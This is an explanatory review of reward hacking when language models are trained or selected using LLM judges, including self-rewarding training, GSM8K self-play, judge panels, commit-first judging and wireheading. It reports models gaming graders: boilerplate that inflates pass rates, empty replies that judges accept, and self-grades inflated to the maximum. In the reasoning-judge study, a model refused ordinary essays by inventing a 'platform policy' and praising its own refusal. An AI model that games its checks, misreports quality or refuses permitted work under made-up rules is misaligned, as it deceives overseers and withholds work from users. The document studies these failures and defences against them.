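| Criticism from a judge that hadn't seen the task | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no criticism | 87% |
| A correct list of the failed constraints | 90% |

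The damage from the uninformed judge grew with each round. A judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints, which is closer to how developers might set one up in practice, did nearly as much harm. On arithmetic, however, the loss was too small to distinguish from noise.

A judge with good criteria can help improve answers. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge used a rubric to pick the kinds of improvement an answer needed, then wrote feedback. One round of revision raised a separate grader's scores in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The grader was also a language model, so preferences it shared with the judge may explain some of the gain.

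Running code gives feedback that doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes strong results for repairing code with this feedback, but warns that tests written by the model are less reliable because they often share the code's mistakes. Without test results, revision can break programs that already work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites experiments in six kinds of task where agents damaged correct work after being told it was faulty.

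*Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) cites evidence that models often fail to find errors they can fix once someone points them out, and that repeated rounds of code repair bring diminishing gains. Models also sometimes keep a wrong answer even after criticism based on the correct answer, according to research cited in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026).

### Optimising a prompt

The same kind of loop can revise a prompt instead of an answer. One model rewrites the instructions for a task, a program runs the task, and the loop keeps the version with the best score. Any loophole the loop finds in the scoring then affects every later answer produced with that prompt.

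*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops, mostly on contracts and compliance documents. In one case, a judge checked whether a model's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate containing words the judge favoured. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at identifying faulty clauses. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases and each figure comes from a single run, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain.

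The optimiser also exploited the program around a judge. One judge was supposed to score code quality from 1 to 5, but the optimiser replaced its entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving scores, so the program filled in a 3 for each missing score. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was closer to the typical human score than the judge's own ratings were. The program selected the broken prompt as the best version, and only a human check caught the problem.

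Tuning the judge can fail in a similar way. Wahi's team adjusted the code-quality judge's prompt until the judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores for 80% of 15 software directories. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched only 51.9%. The full set includes the original 15, of which the judge matched 12, so it matched about 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

That drop looks like overfitting, but the source of the reference scores also changed. Senior engineers scored the first 15 directories and a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39, so some of the new disagreement is between two models.

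None of the four rewrites of the rubric raised agreement on the full set above its starting level of 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, which is agreement on five more directories.

### Weights, selection and prompts compared

A search can exploit a judge by changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs or rewriting its prompt. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks whether any of these methods is inherently more prone to reward hacking than the others and concludes that there is no general ranking. The paper reports no new experiments on language models. Its main illustration is a calculation with five possible outputs and two faulty judges.

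| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.160 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| True quality | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Score from judge A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Score from judge B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Judge A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while judge B greatly overrates the most common one, a. To imitate training, Wahi multiplies each output's probability by e^(λ · score) and rescales, with λ up to 20. For selection, Wahi uses best-of-N with up to 4,096 candidates. To imitate a prompt, Wahi multiplies each probability by e^(t · f), where f is a fixed number for each output, rising from −1 for a to 2 for e, and t ranges from −2 to 2. A prompt in this model can therefore shift probability towards either end of the list, but can't pick out a single output in the middle.

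With these numbers, the average true quality at the strongest setting of each method is:

| Method | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Weights | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With judge A, the limits on the prompt keep it from concentrating on e, the worst of the overrated outputs, but with judge B the overrated output is already common, so the same limits give almost no protection. How the methods rank also depends on where the optimisation stops. Selection with judge A peaks at 0.68 with eight candidates and gets worse with more.

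Keeping the model close to its original behaviour gives only a loose guarantee. If the judge's errors span a range of M, and optimisation moves the distribution of outputs by a KL divergence of d nats, the judge's average overestimate can grow by at most

M · √(d/2).

For best-of-16, d is at most 1.84 nats. With M equal to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.96, which rules out almost nothing. Limiting the number of edits to a prompt doesn't provide even this guarantee, because one new line can completely change a model's behaviour.

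Real systems often combine the methods, and a fault can pass from one to the next. A prompt may produce more answers of a kind that the judge overrates, best-of-N may then select them more often, and training on the selected answers can teach the model to produce them. Training alone can also cause the problem, as in Zhou's self-play experiments, where the judge's approval rate rose but accuracy did not.

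## Training a model on its own verdicts

In best-of-N and revision, a mistaken verdict affects one answer at a time, but training on the same verdicts teaches the model to write more answers like the ones its judge accepted, including those accepted by mistake.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential version of this training. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote four answers to each request and graded each from 0 to 5. Training then made the highest-graded answer more probable relative to the lowest-graded one, and the updated model wrote and graded answers for the next round.

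The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), computes a loss for each pair of answers and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The loss is

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the other one, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before the round, and σ(t) is 1/(1 + e^(−t)). At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the other lowers the loss to 0.63. Nothing in the formula depends on whether either answer is right.

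After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 20.4% of the time, up from 9.9%. The model also became a slightly better judge, and its agreement with human rankings of answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. But its answers more than doubled in length, and judges often give longer answers higher scores. Its accuracy on GSM8K maths problems also fell, from 60.3% to 57.7%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that such methods do poorly on mathematics. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur.

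### Self-play on school mathematics

Zhou ran a similar loop on GSM8K, where an answer key can reveal reward hacking. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without the key. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected for the same question. Zhou used the key only to measure accuracy on 1,319 other questions.

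Training raised the acceptance rate from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge–truth gap, which is the difference between the two rates, grew from 0.51 to 0.74. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy barely changed.

The judge accepted nearly two thirds of wrong answers from the start, which may explain why accuracy didn't improve. If the answers to a question were independent, about 70% of the training pairs would contain two wrong answers, and only 27% would contain a correct answer marked as better than a wrong one. The real share of useful pairs is probably lower, because correct answers cluster on easy questions. The model therefore learned from most pairs which wrong answers its judge accepts.

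The same model writes and judges the answers, so acceptance could also rise because training made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original model judge answers to 128 sampled questions, written before and after training. Its false-positive rate still rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had changed. In the same test, the rate rose from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The wrong answers that passed were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors.

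In a control experiment, Zhou kept the training method and data but rewarded responses that matched the answer key. The judge–truth gap changed by less than 0.01, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts and not from DPO. Accuracy rose by only three points, which shows how little this model could improve without writing out its reasoning, even with a perfect reward.

Zhou then repeated the experiment using Google's Gemma-3-12B to both write and judge the answers. In three of five runs, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, acceptance ended at 60% and 64%. The three hacked runs also produced longer answers, with at least 40% of them cut off at the length limit, up from 14%. Qwen's accepted wrong answers had become shorter, so length alone can't explain both results. The five runs differed only in their random seed, so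 a single clean run is weak evidence that a training method is safe.

### A ceiling on the judge–truth gap

Subtracting a, the share of correct answers, from the acceptance rate a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR gives

gap = (1 − a)·FPR − a·(1 − TPR).

The false-positive rate can't exceed 1 and the subtracted term can't be negative, so the gap is at most 1 − a, where a is accuracy.

When a is the current accuracy, this bound follows from arithmetic and holds for any judge, so it is not falsifiable, although Zhou calls it that. It becomes testable when a is the accuracy before training, because a fall in accuracy could then break it. The table compares the bound calculated from accuracy before training with the gap after training.

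| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, written reasoning | 83.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 0.11 | −0.04 |

An accurate model gives the judge fewer wrong answers to approve, and its training pairs are better because most accepted answers are right. But the judge can still miss many of the remaining errors. With written reasoning, it still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training.

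*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that a model was more likely to learn to exploit a judge on hard problems than on easy ones, even when the judge had the correct answer for comparison. Some of these judges accept empty replies, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Lyu, Zhao and Qin planted 14 kinds of empty reply in the fine-tuning data of Qwen2.5-1.5B, then trained the model against several judges. In seven of twelve matched pairs of runs, an empty reply spread on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time, but none spread on easy problems, which it solved 76% of the time.

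The training method, GRPO, helps explain the difference. It samples a group of eight answers and weights each by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the judge accepts one answer of the eight, that answer gets a weight of 2.47. If it accepts seven, each of them gets 0.35. On a hard problem, an accepted empty reply is often the only accepted answer, so it has a large effect on training.

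Whether an empty reply spreads also depends on how often the model produces it. In all 12 main runs where an empty reply spread, the first to spread was the one for which starting frequency times the judge's false-positive rate was highest. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs. Without planted examples, no empty reply spread within 300 steps.

A low starting accuracy doesn't always lead to reward hacking. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K. The reward was the log-probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost the same as when the reward came from an answer key. Zhou's model started at a similar accuracy but did not improve. The difference is probably that Rentschler and Roberts let their model write out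 its reasoning, which gave it far more room to improve.

With further training, however, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The answers became full of repetition and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". At 90% accuracy, the gap between reward and accuracy can't exceed 0.1, but that limit rises if training lowers accuracy.

### Wrong answers that other judges accept

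If training had only exploited a quirk of Qwen3-4B, other judges should have caught the errors. Zhou had four other models judge the same answers, with no further training. The table shows the percentages of wrong and of correct answers each judge accepted before and after self-play in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Wrong, before | Wrong, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
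| Qwen3-4B (its own answers) | 65.1 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 | 94.5 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 | 74.9 | 63.8 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after the training. Llama's false-positive rate rose the least, but Llama also began rejecting more correct answers, so its verdicts became less informative too.

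Requiring all three model families to agree still let through 55% of wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over the three runs. The panel did barely better than Llama alone, because Qwen and Gemma each rejected fewer than one in ten wrong answers. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would still have accepted 47% of wrong answers (0.906 × 0.918 × 0.568). After training, the weakness of the individual judges thus contributed more to the panel's acceptance of wrong answers than the overlap between their errors did. The overlap mattered more before training, when independent errors would have lowered the acceptance rate from 44% to 24%.

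Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and qᵢ(s) the probability that judge i accepts it. If every qᵢ rises with s, and the judges are otherwise independent, then

P(all accept) = E[q₁(s) · q₂(s) · q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] · E[q₂(s)] · E[q₃(s)].

The right-hand side is the rate for a panel whose judges make errors independently. The inequality holds because the answers one judge is likely to accept are the same ones the others are likely to accept.

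Suppose that each of three judges accepts plausible wrong answers 90% of the time and implausible ones 10% of the time, and that half of the wrong answers are plausible. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%, as does a majority vote. Requiring all three to accept lowers the rate to 36%. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the rate rises to 97% for the majority vote and 73% for the unanimous rule. Any voting rule in which an extra acceptance can't turn approval into rejection also accepts more wrong answers as their plausibility rises.

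The argument assumes that the judges can judge an answer only by how plausible it seems. Zhou measured correlations of only 0.29 to 0.38 between the judges' acceptances of wrong answers, so plausibility isn't the only thing that affects their verdicts. A judge that could detect the errors would violate the assumption and might make the panel reliable.

When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges on the panel accepted, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. The share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the scores of four models, including the one in training, and found the same late collapse as with a single model.

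Models also share errors without being trained to. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors also overlapped between language models and another kind of automatic judge, and that more expensive models didn't remove the overlap.

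### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also told the judge, Qwen3-4B, to solve the problem itself and to reject when unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers produced by self-play. With commit-first judging, the judge wrote its own answer first and accepted a candidate only if the two matched exactly, and the false-positive rate fell to 1.2%.

If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate, its false-positive rate has a ceiling. To accept a wrong candidate, the judge must produce the same wrong answer, which can happen only when the judge is wrong. Therefore

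FPR ≤ 1 − (the judge's accuracy on questions where the candidate is wrong).

Zhou puts Qwen3-4B's accuracy at 93%, for a ceiling of 0.07. The rate is usually lower still because two wrong answers often differ.

The 1.2% figure comes from a sample of 128 questions with roughly 90 wrong answers, so it represents about one mistake. A larger test on all 1,319 questions supports it. Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the candidate answer, then compared the two answers. This method accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

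Zhou concludes that seeing the candidate first anchors the judge to it. But the comparison may also reflect how much reasoning each judge could do. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens for its reply, and the required format put the score before the explanation. If the judge followed that order, it gave its verdict before writing any reasoning. The commit-first judge wrote the correct answer 97% of the time, and it seems to have needed written reasoning to do so, since the same model solved only about 20% of the problems when Zhou suppressed its reasoning. In the Gemma experiment, the model that solved the problems had 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256. Giving both judges the same opportunity to reason would show how much of the improvement comes from committing first.

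Basing the training reward on a solution the judge produced without seeing the candidate answer prevented the inflation. Across three runs, this reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. It also prevented inflation in three runs with Gemma as the author and Qwen3-4B as the judge. Those three runs may have avoided inflation by luck, since two of the five ordinary runs did too, but the false-positive rate also stayed near 0.5% throughout. Accuracy did not improve noticeably in either experiment.

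These conditions were favourable because Zhou suppressed the author's reasoning but not the judge's, so a judge that solved 93% of the problems was checking an author that solved about 20%. A developer with such a judge could use its answers instead of the author's.

The protection could be much weaker if the author and judge had the same ability. Suppose a model gets 93% of questions right with full reasoning and checks each answer by solving the question again. The 7% it got wrong are mostly questions it finds hard. If it solves only 20% of those on the second attempt, its false-positive rate can be at most 80%. If half of its new wrong answers match the old ones, it accepts 40% of its errors.

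Kim and colleagues tested something close to this by using one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because shared mistakes counted as correct answers. They underrated more accurate models because correct answers were marked wrong wherever the judge was mistaken. Zhou's best-of-N tests on code showed a related limit. Committing first made the smallest judge worse.

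Commit-first judging also needs answers that a program can match exactly. Two good essays are unlikely to match word for word, and so are two correct programs. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests, but leaves this for future work.

### Longer reasoning in the judge

For tasks with no reference answer to check against, developers can have the judge reason before it scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that do this with judges that score immediately. The judges were separate from the models in training, so the models weren't scoring their own outputs.

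The researchers treated scores from 0 to 9 by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, as the measure of true quality. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate those scores, then used them as judges to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on general requests.

Training against judges that scored immediately led to ordinary reward hacking. Most of the trained models eventually got the top score from the small judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Giving the judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b or penalising movement away from the original model didn't prevent it either.

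With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then sharply. The researchers read the answers of a model trained this way from Llama 3.1 8B and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits to change in order to succeed, it refused, citing a "platform policy". It then wrote a marker suggesting that its response had ended, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a policy that banned this kind of essay. All 100 or so answers they inspected followed this pattern. The instructions to gpt-oss-120b already included warnings against such tricks, and stronger warnings didn't help.

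The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers in pairs for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The trained model scored 89.6% on the creative writing part, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the harder general requests, but a version trained with a pairwise reasoning judge reached 86.2%, close to the 86.8% of OpenAI's o3. The models trained from Qwen scored lower on the benchmark.

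Ordinary tests of the judges did not predict this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. The successful reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. Training against reasoning judges that had not learned from this written reasoning led to ordinary reward hacking, even though the 4-billion-parameter version scored 85.1, almost the same as its successful counterpart. One possible explanation is that the small judge picked up gpt-oss-120b's blind spots along with its reasoning, so answers optimised to exploit the small judge also exploited gpt-oss-120b.

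Self-praise has appeared in other training runs. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes models trained to predict how software environments respond, warns that a model can raise its score by inserting praise for its own output. The models' developers based part of the reward on fixed rules that a judge's biases can't affect.

### When training can change the grade

In the experiments above, a model had to write an answer that a judge would accept. If training also changes how the model grades itself, the reward can rise without any change in the answer. Researchers call this kind of interference with how reward is measured *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats repeatedly stimulated their own brains with electrodes.

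In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model graded itself from 0 to 1 after each answer, and that grade was the reward. In another, it also graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality. In a third, it didn't grade itself.

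When a model's own grade is its reward, it gets the most reward by always awarding itself 1, whatever the quality of its answers. If their average quality is 0.2, grading them accurately would give it an average reward of only 0.2. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95, but measured quality was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the model that didn't grade itself.

Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average measured quality, was about 0.92 for summaries when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't. The difference, 0.37, is a better estimate of the reward's effect than the full 0.92. The other 0.55 may not all be overconfidence, because the researchers measured summaries by their word overlap with a reference, and a good summary in different words scores low. When the grade set the reward, inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is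 clear. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the problems right, so a model can learn a task while inflating its grades.

### Where self-reward has improved accuracy

Self-reward has worked best on problems whose answers are easy to check. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The judge was a fixed copy of the model and received only the final expression, so persuasive explanations couldn't affect it.

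The researchers tried four prompts for the judge. With three of them, the model found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the reward diverged from true performance. With the most explicit prompt, performance improved by about 20%, the same as when a program checked the answers. Training needed no answer key, but the researchers had refined the prompt to reduce false positives, and they needed an outside check to see which prompts had failed.

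They also trained the model on integration problems it had generated. It scored 43% on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a university mathematics contest, which they report as an 8% improvement. The exam has only 20 problems, so the one-point lead over GPT-4o's 42% is too small to show that the model is better. In a related test on simpler integrals, the judge wrongly accepted or rejected about 10% of answers, yet accuracy kept improving. Training can still work when the judge makes some errors, as long as its verdicts favour correct answers.

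A judge doesn't have to be better at a task than the model it trains. With GPT-4o as the judge, a stronger 7-billion-parameter model went from 50% to 67% on the same exam, even though GPT-4o scored 42%. An integral is much easier to check than to find, because differentiating the answer should give back the original expression. Commit-first judging would lose this advantage, since a judge that solves 42% of the problems would reject many correct answers.

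Giving the judge a few correct answers can also stabilise self-reward. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 10% of the judge's prompts, accuracy no longer collapsed in long training runs. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

The logarithmic reward may help explain why so few were enough. Persuading the judge to raise its probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the reward by only 0.095. If the judge can see the correct answer and gives a wrong answer a "Yes" probability of 0.0001, the reward is −9.2. Even if this happens on only one prompt in a hundred, the penalty averages 0.092 per prompt, which cancels almost the whole gain.
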